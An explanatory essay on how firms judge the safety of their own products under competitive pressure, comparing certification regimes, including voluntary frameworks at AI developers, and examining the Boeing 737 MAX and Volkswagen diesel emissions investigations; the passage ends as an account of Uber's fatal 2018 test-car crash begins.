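# Industry Self-Assessment of Safety Under Competitive Pressure

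## Who judges whether a dangerous product is safe

In industry self-assessment of safety, a firm judges from its own tests whether its product is safe enough to sell or use. The practice is common in dangerous industries. US carmakers declare that their own cars meet the federal standards, aircraft makers do much of the checking for government certification, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems largely decide for themselves when a model is ready. Where regulators or outside auditors take part, they often work from the firm's data.

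A firm that judges the safety of its own product has a conflict of interest, because it earns nothing from the product until somebody decides it is safe. A narrower question is whether the firm's judgement gets worse when a competitor is about to sell first, charge less or apply a looser standard. Answering that requires knowing which parts of the judgement the firm makes itself.

### Four tasks

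The word "certify" covers several jobs, and people who argue about who certified a product often have different ones in mind. Someone writes the standard, such as how much force a seat belt must bear or which AI capabilities call for extra safeguards. Someone runs the tests. Someone uses the results to declare that the product meets the standard, and whoever does this is a certifier, whether the maker employs them, pays them or has no tie to them. Someone may also have the power to stop a sale, by withholding permission beforehand or ordering a recall afterwards. A rival's launch date can lead people to shorten the tests without changing the standard, so it matters which job is under pressure and who does it.

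### Five regimes

US motor vehicles are the standard case of self-certification, in which the maker declares that its product meets a public standard and needs no approval before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, writes the standards. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) explains that the maker must exercise "reasonable care" in certifying a vehicle, and that the agency itself certifies none. NHTSA tests vehicles once they are on sale. *OVSC Mission* describes how its compliance office buys new vehicles from dealerships, to get what a consumer would get, and sends them to independent laboratories under contract. An apparent failure opens an investigation in which the maker can examine the failed car and question the laboratory's staff. If the government makes a final decision that the vehicle does not comply, the U.S.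 Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 30118* requires the Secretary of Transportation to order the maker to notify owners and remedy the fault. Makers do not have to follow the agency's test procedures in their own testing. NHTSA (2020) restated its position that the procedures apply to its own compliance tests, and that a maker need not design a vehicle to be testable under them in order to self-certify.

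Aircraft regulators use delegated certification, in which the regulator keeps the power to approve but lets the maker's own staff make many of the findings. A US company generally cannot build a new airliner for sale until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design by issuing a type certificate, according to *Aircraft Certification* (2022) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. Under the delegated powers the FAA describes in *Types of Organizational Designation Authorizations*, a maker may manage the certification programme, make findings of compliance, and issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to operate. It may not issue an original or amended type certificate.

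GAO found that before FAA staff sign, they check whether the maker's package is complete and review the compliance determinations in high-risk areas, but do not customarily re-examine the technical basis. Officials at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency told GAO that their engineers do evaluate it. The FAA can refuse to sign, but its decision rests in good part on the work of the maker's employees.

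A credit rating is an auditee-pays audit, an outside check that the firm being checked chooses and pays for. The danger here is financial. A company that wants to sell bonds pays a rating agency to grade how likely they are to default. The agency applies its own published method to data that come largely from the company. It has no legal power to block the bonds, but a poor grade can still stop the sale because many investors are allowed to hold only highly rated debt.

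A medicine's maker designs and pays for the clinical trials, but a regulator reviews the results and decides whether the medicine can be sold. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its reviewers are independent of the maker, but fees from applicants fund part of their work, and most of the evidence they review comes from the applicant.

AI developers work mainly under their own rules. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the current best level of capability. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include companies up to a year behind the state of the art. A developer's safety framework is its published rules on which capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each result requires. A system card is the report it publishes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually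 at release. Outside testers sometimes take part, but Brundage and colleagues observe that those who use non-public information work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

| Regime | Writes the standard | Runs the tests | Signs off | Can stop a sale | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
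| Self-certification (US motor vehicles) | NHTSA | The maker; after sale, NHTSA's contractors on samples | The maker | No regulator before sale; afterwards the government can order a recall | The maker for its tests, NHTSA for the samples |
| Delegated certification (US aircraft) | FAA | The maker | The maker's designated staff on many findings; FAA on the design | FAA, before and after sale | The maker for tests and its designated staff; public funds for FAA staff |
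| Auditee-pays audit (credit ratings) | The rating agency | The agency, largely on the issuer's data | The agency | Not the agency; investors can refuse to buy | The issuer |
| Government approval on the maker's data (medicines) | Law and FDA | The maker and its contractors | FDA | FDA, before and after sale | The maker for trials and fees; public funds for the rest |
| Voluntary frameworks (AI developers) | The developer | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | The developer | Chiefly the developer; no US regulator has to approve a release first | The developer, for its own tests |

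In every row of the table, the firm runs the tests or supplies most of the data. The regimes differ more in who else signs off and in whether anyone outside the firm can block the product before it reaches customers. Of the products listed, only aircraft and medicines are subject to such a veto.

### Why regulators rely on firms

The FAA has depended on outsiders since the 1920s. In *Aviation Safety* (2004), GAO counted about 13,400 private individuals and 180 organisations with authority to act for the agency, who performed more than 90 percent of its certification activities. That figure includes work by doctors who examine pilots and inspectors who check repairs, so it does not mean that manufacturers approved 90 percent of each new airliner. FAA officials told GAO that delegation freed their staff to work on new and complex designs and gave the agency technical expertise it lacked. Delegation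 also allowed firms to get certificates sooner.

The FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX And 787 Jets Safe*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing. The figures are loose and the source is weak, but Boeing would still have far more engineers if they were off by half. Pressure to delegate has also come from outside the agency. In 2012, a joint government and industry report urged the FAA to expand its delegation programme and use it fully, to manage workload and keep pace with new technology, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG, 2015).

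Companies also judge their own products because they have better access to the design, and giving outside reviewers more staff would only partly close that gap. The engineers who built a product know which alternatives they dropped and which early tests went badly. Outsiders learn this only by getting inside the company or being told. The gap is wide in AI. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad findings, though they accept that many of the details should stay confidential.

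*Boeing 737 Max* (Stubblefield, 2026) describes the drawback of relying on industry as an expertise gap, in which innovation outpaces the regulator's knowledge and oversight moves into the industry itself. Regulators then have to supervise people whose work they may not be able to repeat. In 2004, GAO found that the FAA had evaluated only 6 of its 18 delegation programmes in seven years, but also reported finding no systematic safety problems linked to this oversight.

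The FAA tries to protect the delegated staff from their employer. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says they must take training on interference, report any they encounter, and put aviation safety ahead of the company's commercial interests. The FAA can also suspend or end a delegation at any time. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, over production quality. It restored Boeing's authority for both in July 2026 (FAA, 2026). Still, as View from the Wing points out, Boeing employs and pays the people who act for the FAA.

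### Three routes of competitive pressure

Competitive pressure is the expected loss of sales, rank or funding from being slower, more expensive or stricter than a rival. It can affect a safety judgement in three ways. The examples below use Tarn, a fictional maker of home batteries.

- Less time before launch. Tarn has planned twelve weeks of fire tests, a rival announces a spring launch, and Tarn stops testing after five.
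- Standards lowered to match a rival. Tarn's own rule is that a battery must survive 1,000 overcharges, the rival sells batteries that survive 600, and Tarn rewrites its rule to 600.
- Customers who choose the most lenient certifier. Tarn and its competitors take their batteries to whichever laboratory passes the most, until the strict laboratory relaxes its tests to keep its business.

The last route differs from the others because the damage comes from competition between certifiers. It can happen even when makers don't compete with each other, as long as they can choose who checks them.

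Each regime gives firms different opportunities to weaken safety assessments under competitive pressure. A carmaker cannot lower a federal standard, but it can reduce its margin above the minimum. NHTSA's compliance office advises carmakers to test more stringently than the agency does, but a firm that stops doing so breaks no rule. A US aircraft maker cannot choose a regulator other than the FAA, but its schedule can put pressure on the employees who make the findings. A bond issuer can choose among rating agencies. An AI developer has all three opportunities, since it sets its own launch date, writes its own standard and picks its outside testers. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the firms they audit. Evidence is needed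 to establish whether firms use these opportunities.

### Telling rivalry from thrift and error

Suppose Tarn's batteries catch fire in people's homes. The rival's launch may have caused Tarn's bad safety assessment. But Tarn's managers may have just wanted to save money, as a monopolist might, or its engineers may have misread sound tests. Blaming the rival means claiming that Tarn would have judged the same batteries differently without one. Nobody can observe that case, so investigators look for substitutes for it.

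Timing can help show whether competition led a firm to loosen its safety assessment. A test plan that shrank the week after a rival's announcement is stronger evidence of competitive pressure than a plan that was always short. Spending is also evidence, because a firm that pays overtime and rush fees to finish early is not trying to save money. Honest error should reject some good batteries as well as pass some bad ones, so mistakes that only pass bad batteries suggest another cause, though that cause could be skimped testing. Thrift and rivalry can also overlap, as when a firm cuts its test budget because a competitor has cut its price. The best evidence comes from a change that the firm did not choose. If a rival enters one region and not another for reasons unrelated to safety, and assessments loosen only where it entered, thrift and error are unlikely explanations.

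A list of famous failures leaves out the launches that went well, so readers can't use it to compare failure rates with and without competition. Suppose firms launch 900 products against a close rival and 100 without one, and 1% of each group fails. The list will contain nine failures with a rival and one without, even though rivalry made no difference to the risk. If the products without a rival failed twice as often, competition would be making products safer, but the list would still contain nine failures with a rival and only two without. Researchers call this selection on the outcome, because the cases were chosen for having ended badly. Hindsight adds to the problem, because investigators read every email about the schedule after a crash, while similar emails from successful projects go unread.

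Delegation at Boeing offers a small example of a better-designed comparison. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks, and the FAA reported comparable production quality findings over eight months, whoever signed. The manufacturer and models stayed the same while the signatory changed. But Boeing knew that the FAA was watching, and the certificates concern finished aircraft, not the safety of the design. Competition with Airbus was also no weaker in one week than in the next, so the comparison provides evidence about the effect of who signs but not about the effect of competition.

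Each kind of evidence can establish something different. Accident investigators can often compel documents and testimony, so they can reconstruct how one assessment went wrong and what people in the firm knew, but not how often the same pressure did no harm. Market data on thousands of inspections or ratings can show whether leniency rises with competition and, where an outside event changed the number of competitors, whether competition was the cause. Researchers using such data usually have to accept a proxy for safety, such as a pass rate. Experimenters can assign rivalry at random and so test whether it causes a change in behavior in the laboratory, but volunteers playing for small sums may not behave like engineers with a launch date. A formal model can show which conditions would lead firms to cut safety, but not whether those conditions hold. An AI developer's written rules are evidence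 of what it has promised, and its releases are evidence of whether it kept the promise. Its reasons usually stay inside the company unless documents or former staff reveal them.

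## The Boeing 737 MAX investigations

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The FAA had certified the new model in March 2017. In both crashes a faulty sensor set off flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down, and most MAX pilots did not know the software existed.

Investigators obtained many of Boeing's internal records, so the case gives an unusually close view of a manufacturer judging its own product. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's staff gathered an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, and held two dozen formal interviews. Only the Democratic staff wrote the report, and they meant it as an indictment,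 but they quote enough emails and meeting minutes for readers to check many of their conclusions.

### Airbus and the new engines

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines, and promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing had been considering an all-new replacement for its 737 since 2005. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees in January 2011 that he didn't think the company would put new engines on the 737, because it was hard to find a compelling business case for doing so. He thought Boeing should probably introduce a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade instead.

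That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years, called Boeing's chief executive to say that American was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets and that Boeing would have to offer something similar soon. In July American ordered 260 aircraft of the A320 family, half of them neos, and pledged to buy 100 737s of the existing model and 100 with new engines. Boeing launched the re-engined 737 in August, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

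The House committee's account of the phone call comes from newspaper reporting, but it fits the public dates well. The dates also help to distinguish competitive pressure from a desire to save money. In 2011 an industry analyst estimated that an all-new aircraft would cost around $10 billion and re-engining the 737 about $3 billion. Boeing already had the cheaper option in January, when Albaugh spoke against it. By August, Boeing had changed its mind after nearly losing one of its most loyal customers to Airbus.

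Boeing put new engines on an old aircraft design, as Airbus had just done. This was not a decision to accept more danger, but it affected safety because the MAX's engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing wrote software to compensate, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

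### Keeping pilots out of simulators

Airlines that already flew the 737 wanted their pilots to move to the MAX cheaply. The FAA decides how much extra training pilots need when they switch to a new version of an aircraft, and Boeing wanted it to choose Level B, which requires no time in a flight simulator. The MAX's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told the House committee's staff that Level B was a "design objective" of the programme. Under a December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US customer, Boeing would have had to cut the price of each MAX it delivered to the airline by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 on firm order and an option on 191 more, so the discounts could have totalled between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

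Boeing's aim of avoiding simulator training also affected the aircraft's design. In 2013 a Boeing engineer proposed adding synthetic airspeed, a computed estimate that can be compared with the measured speed, as Boeing had done on its larger 787. Managers rejected the proposal because of its cost and because it might have led to a simulator training requirement.

At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, emphasising that it was a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to present it as an addition to Speed Trim, a system the 737 already had. A Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan, and the committee has no evidence that he told the FAA about it.

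It is harder to say how much of this was due to Airbus. An airline with hundreds of 737s had a good reason to stay with Boeing as long as its pilots could switch to the MAX easily, which helped Boeing compete with the A320neo. But Boeing would have wanted easy switching even without competitors, since airlines could have put off buying and kept flying their older 737s. The Southwest contract is direct evidence of pressure from a customer, while Airbus's part in that pressure is a reasonable inference.

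The evidence on schedule and cost is also mixed. Senior managers kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to the day the first MAX was powered up and then to its first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called the clock an "excitement generator" but accepted that it was there to remind staff of the schedule. After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule. The clock and the stock options suggest that Boeing was racing a competitor. However, in 2012 Boeing also cut 2,000 hours from avionics regression testing, which rechecks electronics after changes, and considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours in an engineering simulator. The House committee lists these cuts as examples of production pressure but says their purpose was to lower costs, and a monopolist might have made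 the same cuts.

### How MCAS gained power

MCAS automatically moves the horizontal stabiliser, a tail surface that tilts the aircraft up or down. It responds to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The MAX has two sensors that measure this angle, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS took its reading from only one.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond to such a fault within four seconds. According to the House committee, Boeing included the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of the Boeing engineers who represented the FAA knew of it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing replied that it had not been required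 to share the documents.

In December 2015, one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing left the system dependent on one sensor.

In March 2016, Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that gave MCAS more authority to move the stabiliser at low speed. Boeing needed the change to meet the FAA's safety rules on how an aircraft must behave near a stall. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the manual for flight crews, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee says it is unclear whether Boeing coordinated the redesign approval and the request.

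Boeing did not redo its safety analysis for the more powerful version of MCAS or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed. It had also judged it extremely improbable that one angle-of-attack sensor would be lost and the other would then give wrong readings, so it did not analyse that case, although it knew that a slow response from the pilots could then be catastrophic. In both crashes, bad data from a single sensor activated MCAS.

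On a test flight in June 2016, MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft. An FAA representative then raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, but his Boeing colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted them. Another engineer asked whether MCAS's ability to activate repeatedly was a safety problem. A colleague didn't think so, except that a pilot could fight the system "and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabiliser far out of position. Much the same happened to the Lion Air crew two years later.

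Teal told the committee's staff that, when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the advice of the programme's engineers, none of whom he formally supervised.

Some of this looks like honest error. The engineers assumed that a trained pilot would recognise the fault quickly, and nobody senior considered the sensor, the repetition and the test result together. Honest error should sometimes have made Boeing too cautious as well, but a committee investigating two crashes had no reason to look for over-engineered features. The June 2013 minutes are harder to explain as a mistake, because the people in the room saw how regulators might respond if they thought MCAS was new, and chose their words to avoid that response. The reasons they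 gave were cost, certification and training, and they didn't mention Airbus in the passages the committee quotes.

### Whom the deputised engineers answered to

The FAA delegates work to Boeing through its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which it created in 2005 and had fully in place by 2009. The Boeing employees who act for the agency form a unit within the company. During the MAX project, they were called authorized representatives.

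Boeing's engineers must show through tests and analysis that a part or system complies with the FAA's rules. Someone acting on the government's behalf must then find that it complies. For delegated tasks, that person is one of Boeing's authorized representatives. The FAA is supposed to review the riskier findings before it certifies the design.

The FAA meant to delegate well-understood or low-risk designs and stay directly involved in anything new or safety-critical. It initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Some increase may be normal as a design settles and the regulator becomes familiar with it. But MCAS changed a great deal in those years, and Boeing never classed it as a safety-critical system, a classification that would have drawn more FAA attention. The FAA therefore relied partly on Boeing's own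 judgement when deciding what to examine closely.

An authorized representative formally answers to the FAA for the findings and to Boeing for everything else, including employment. When representatives on the MAX had concerns, they took them to colleagues and managers at Boeing. The House committee documented four instances in which representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests. Three of these concerned MCAS: the plan to play down its novelty, the ten-second test, and the worries after the 2016 flight.

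The 737 MAX design included a cockpit alert to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing complained to its supplier that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft because the software had tied it to an optional display. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft on which the alert did not work, and had not told the airlines or the FAA itself. The FAA later said that its safety rules did not require the alert, but that it had to work on every aircraft because it was part of the approved design.

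The committee accepts that representatives who did not pass on what they knew often had no duty to do so. This is arguably a more serious problem for delegation than a few representatives breaking the rules would be, because the FAA had delegated most of the tasks on the MAX without making sure that it would be told what the representatives learned.

The lead administrator of Boeing's ODA programme also had a conflict of interest, because the same person was the company's vice president for safety, security and compliance. In 2015, after finding that employees who should have represented the FAA were representing Boeing, the agency obtained a settlement stating that the two most senior people in the programme "will not advocate" for the company. Yet according to the House committee, the lead administrator's deputy wrote to the FAA in January 2019, between the crashes, arguing for Level A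 training on MCAS, which is even lighter than Level B.

Engineers who did go to the FAA could not be sure the agency would support them. The committee describes cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists and sided with Boeing, including on rudder cable protection on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a February 2020 draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 43% of respondents believed the agency delegated too much to industry, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees don't report safety problems.

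### The 2016 staff survey

In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its own representatives about pressure. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting potential undue pressure.

The first figure is the share of respondents who reported undue pressure, though people often quote it as if four in ten engineers had admitted to bending a finding. The committee writes in its summary that respondents "perceived" this pressure and later that they said they had "experienced" it, but neither version means that they gave in. The percentages also cover only those who chose to answer. Staff with a grievance may have been keener to respond, while frightened staff may have kept quiet even in a survey. The respondents were Boeing's representatives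 in general, so the 39% does not measure pressure on the MAX programme specifically.

The survey is weak evidence about competition. Undue pressure can also come from a deadline, a budget or a bad manager, and the committee does not compare the figures with an earlier survey to show whether pressure rose after Airbus launched the A320neo. The survey is stronger evidence about delegation, because the FAA cannot oversee every finding and depends on its deputies to report undue pressure. If almost three in ten worry about the consequences of reporting it, the FAA will hear about fewer cases than occur.

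### The crashes and the estimate between them

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. It gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS began to push the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, worked out the problem and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not write in the maintenance log that they had used the cutout switches. A new crew flew the same aircraft the following morning. They countered MCAS's nose-down commands more than 20 times before the jet hit the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing 189 people.

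Boeing and the FAA knew within weeks of the Lion Air crash that MCAS needed changing. In December 2018 FAA staff estimated that, if it were left unchanged, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its life, with over 2,900 deaths. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

The House committee treats the decision to keep the plane flying as a gamble with the public's safety. Fifteen crashes over an assumed thirty years of service would average one every two years, and the FAA expected a fix much sooner than that, so the estimate was less of a forecast of the second crash than it sounds. This makes the decision easier to understand, if not to excuse. But a modern airliner that crashes every two years because of one known fault is extraordinarily dangerous, and the FAA was telling the public that it lacked the data to justify a grounding. Ali Bahrami,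 the agency's head of aviation safety, said a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began to give false readings just after takeoff. MCAS activated four times in about six minutes, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

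In January and February 2019, before the second crash, FAA staff carried out the agency's first detailed analysis of MCAS. Their draft report found no breach of the regulations, though it commented on some of the assumptions that Boeing had made and the FAA had accepted. Boeing said the MAX was compliant, and the draft supported that claim. The company passed the public standard even though it had badly misjudged the danger.

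### Where the investigations put the blame

At least five official bodies reviewed the certification of the MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which brought together experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019. A Special Committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation reported in January 2020. The House committee reported in September 2020, and the Transportation Department's inspector general published an audit in February 2021. In December 2021, the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee released a report based on accounts from seven whistleblowers.

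| Investigation | Main criticism | View of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019) | The FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently | Signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives |
| Special Committee (2020) | Mild: the certification system works and needs improvement | Keep it |
| House committee (2020) | Commercial pressure and concealment at Boeing, weak oversight by the FAA | Excessive, with built-in conflicts of interest |
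| Inspector general (2021) | Gaps in the FAA's guidance, communication and engineering staff | The FAA still oversees Boeing's representatives poorly |
| Senate Commerce Committee staff (2021) | Pressure on engineers, too little technical expertise at the FAA | The FAA's oversight has eroded |

The House committee puts far more weight on competition from Airbus than the other four bodies do. It lists competition with the A320neo first among its themes and links it to one specific decision, the 2011 choice to re-engine the 737. The other four mainly reviewed how the FAA certifies aircraft, and their central findings concern the regulator's capacity and Boeing's culture. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports the inspector general's view that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that limits in the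 process led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

These accounts can all be true. A representative whose manager is pressing for a signature may not know whether the manager is worried about Airbus, the budget or a bonus, and an investigator who interviews the representative will record "undue pressure". Still, the history of Boeing's 787 gives reason to doubt that the A320neo explains the safety failures as well as it explains the new engines. In January 2013 regulators around the world grounded the 787 after two incidents with its lithium-ion batteries. The National Transportation Safety Board found inadequate oversight by the FAA, serious deficiencies that both the FAA and Boeing's representatives had missed, and flawed assumptions in Boeing's safety assessment. The House committee itself points out how closely this resembles the MAX. Boeing had begun the 787 years before the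 A320neo existed, so the same weaknesses could appear without that particular threat, although the 787 also competed with Airbus.

The Special Committee's more favorable view of delegation deserves consideration. Its members pointed out that the manufacturer must always show that its design complies, whoever checks the evidence, and that the FAA remains responsible for finding that it does. They could also cite the FAA's report, shortly before the first crash, that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95% in twenty years, a period in which the agency delegated heavily. Critics who blame delegation for the MAX crashes need to explain why it did not cause many more disasters.

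The passenger safety record reflects pilots, maintenance and air traffic control as well as design, and most flights in those years were on aircraft whose worst faults were already known. The record is therefore weak evidence of how well the system handles a new function on a new model. The Special Committee was also judging a system run by the department that had appointed it. Its argument is a good one against abolishing delegation, but much weaker as a defense of the way the FAA delegated on the MAX.

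### Reform, and what Boeing got back

During the 20-month grounding, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors and no longer activates repeatedly. In January 2020, the company also recommended simulator training for MAX pilots, which it had tried to avoid for eight years.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS to the FAA, which closes the gap that had let the ten-second test go undisclosed. The FAA must also approve the individuals who act on its behalf inside a company, and a company that interferes with them can face civil penalties. When the inspector general's audit appeared two months later, the chairman of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) was already pressing the FAA to implement the act "without delay".

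The act also set up a panel of experts to examine safety culture and delegation at Boeing. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its workforce saw the company's safety culture very differently. Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit, which gave managers fewer chances to retaliate against the FAA's representatives, but the panel thought retaliation was still possible.

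A few weeks earlier, in January 2024, a door-sized panel had blown out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. According to Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026), the accident exposed "sloppy workmanship" in Boeing's factories. The FAA capped production of the MAX and also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Boeing would have owed Southwest about the same amount on three aircraft if the FAA had required simulator training.

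In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor on the MAX production line, warned the head of the 737 programme about the factory, writing that he was hesitant about putting his own family on a Boeing aircraft. He recommended temporarily stopping the line, but Boeing did not slow it. The House committee found no evidence that the problems he described contributed to either crash, so his warning is more relevant to the door panel failure than to MCAS. In April 2025 Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, took a different position publicly, telling a hearing that the company would not raise production until its factories were stable, according to Fortune.

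The FAA guards against design flaws with a type certificate and against faults in individual aircraft with an airworthiness certificate for each one. The MCAS flaw was part of the approved design, so every correctly built MAX had it, and an inspector comparing a finished aircraft with the drawings would have found nothing wrong. A badly fitted door panel is a fault in one aircraft, and a final inspection has at least a chance of catching it.

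News reports often misdescribe Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates. Virginia Business' *FAA restores Boeing’s self-certification for 737 Max, 787* (2025) calls it self-certification, but Boeing issues the certificates as the FAA's delegate, and only for aircraft built to a design the FAA has approved. Claims Journal lists the loss of that power among the penalties for the door-panel accident, but the FAA had already withdrawn it for the MAX in 2019.

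When the grounding ended, the FAA announced that it would issue the airworthiness certificates for all newly built MAX aircraft itself and review each aircraft in person. The Alaska Airlines aircraft whose panel blew out was certified under this arrangement, so taking the final signature away from Boeing did not stop a badly assembled aircraft from reaching an airline.

When the FAA gave part of the power back to Boeing in September 2025, it was still capping MAX output at 38 a month, Virginia Business reported. The FAA returned the rest on 20 July 2026. It says its inspectors will now spend more of their time earlier in manufacturing, where they can find problems before the aircraft is finished, and that it will watch Boeing's safety culture closely. It had already renewed Boeing's wider ODA authority for three years in May 2025.

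Boeing has a clear commercial interest in the decision. Claims Journal describes the certificate work as crucial to raising production and deliveries while Boeing challenges Airbus. Under the 2020 act, the engineers who make findings on Boeing's next design will have more protection than their predecessors had on the MAX, but Boeing will still pay them and Airbus will still be its main rival.

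## Other accident inquiries and the patterns they share

At Boeing, investigators could connect one important decision to a named competitor. Four other inquiries help test whether such a connection is usual when a firm misjudges or misreports the dangers of its own product. They concern Volkswagen's diesel cars, an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, a Cruise robotaxi that dragged one along the road, and the Titan submersible. Like the MAX, all four cases were picked because they ended badly.

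### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Before Volkswagen could sell diesel cars in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to certify each model year. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issued its own approval. As with medicines, the regulators relied on the maker's data. Volkswagen submitted results from a published laboratory test for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases. Its representative also signed a statement that the emission controls would not create an unreasonable risk to public health.

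The limits on these gases became much stricter for 2007. In the statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors in engine development realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel that met the new limits and also attracted enough American buyers. They had engineers write software that recognised the laboratory test from its fixed driving pattern. The car met the limits during the test, but on the road it cut back its emission controls and sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

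Some engineers objected. In May 2006, one warned colleagues that the function existed purely to beat the test and could not go into the American cars in that form. That autumn, lower-level engineers, with their supervisors' support, raised the matter with the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. In November he told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught. His successor also decided to continue after a contentious meeting in October 2007.

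In 2012 parts began to fail in some of the cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road. They explained this to two senior supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. The engineers then made the software better at detecting tests by having it check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. Volkswagen installed the new version during maintenance and told customers it was an improvement.

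Outsiders exposed the cheating by testing cars on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University measured three vehicles and found that two, both from the Volkswagen group, emitted up to about 40 times the limit. CARB asked the company increasingly specific questions, and Volkswagen's staff gave false explanations for more than a year. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars controlled their emissions differently in tests than on the road. Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of the vehicles in the US and agreed to pay $4.3 billion, including a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

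Volkswagen's engineers knew what their cars emitted, but the company declared something else, so better internal testing would not have helped. The EPA could block a car before it went on sale, a power NHTSA lacks for car safety, but Volkswagen could predict the test on which the EPA's decision depended.

In the statement of facts, Volkswagen and the prosecutors describe the commercial motive as customer demand and "marketability", and they name no competitor. Audi's engineers, for example, limited how much exhaust-cleaning fluid the cars used, because more would have needed a bigger tank and left less room in the boot. Buyers who care about boot space are presumably comparing cars, so competition probably mattered in a general way. But the prosecutors had to prove a fraud rather than explain it, and they did not connect the decision to any rival's launch or price.

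### Uber's missing backups

On 18 March 2018 a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

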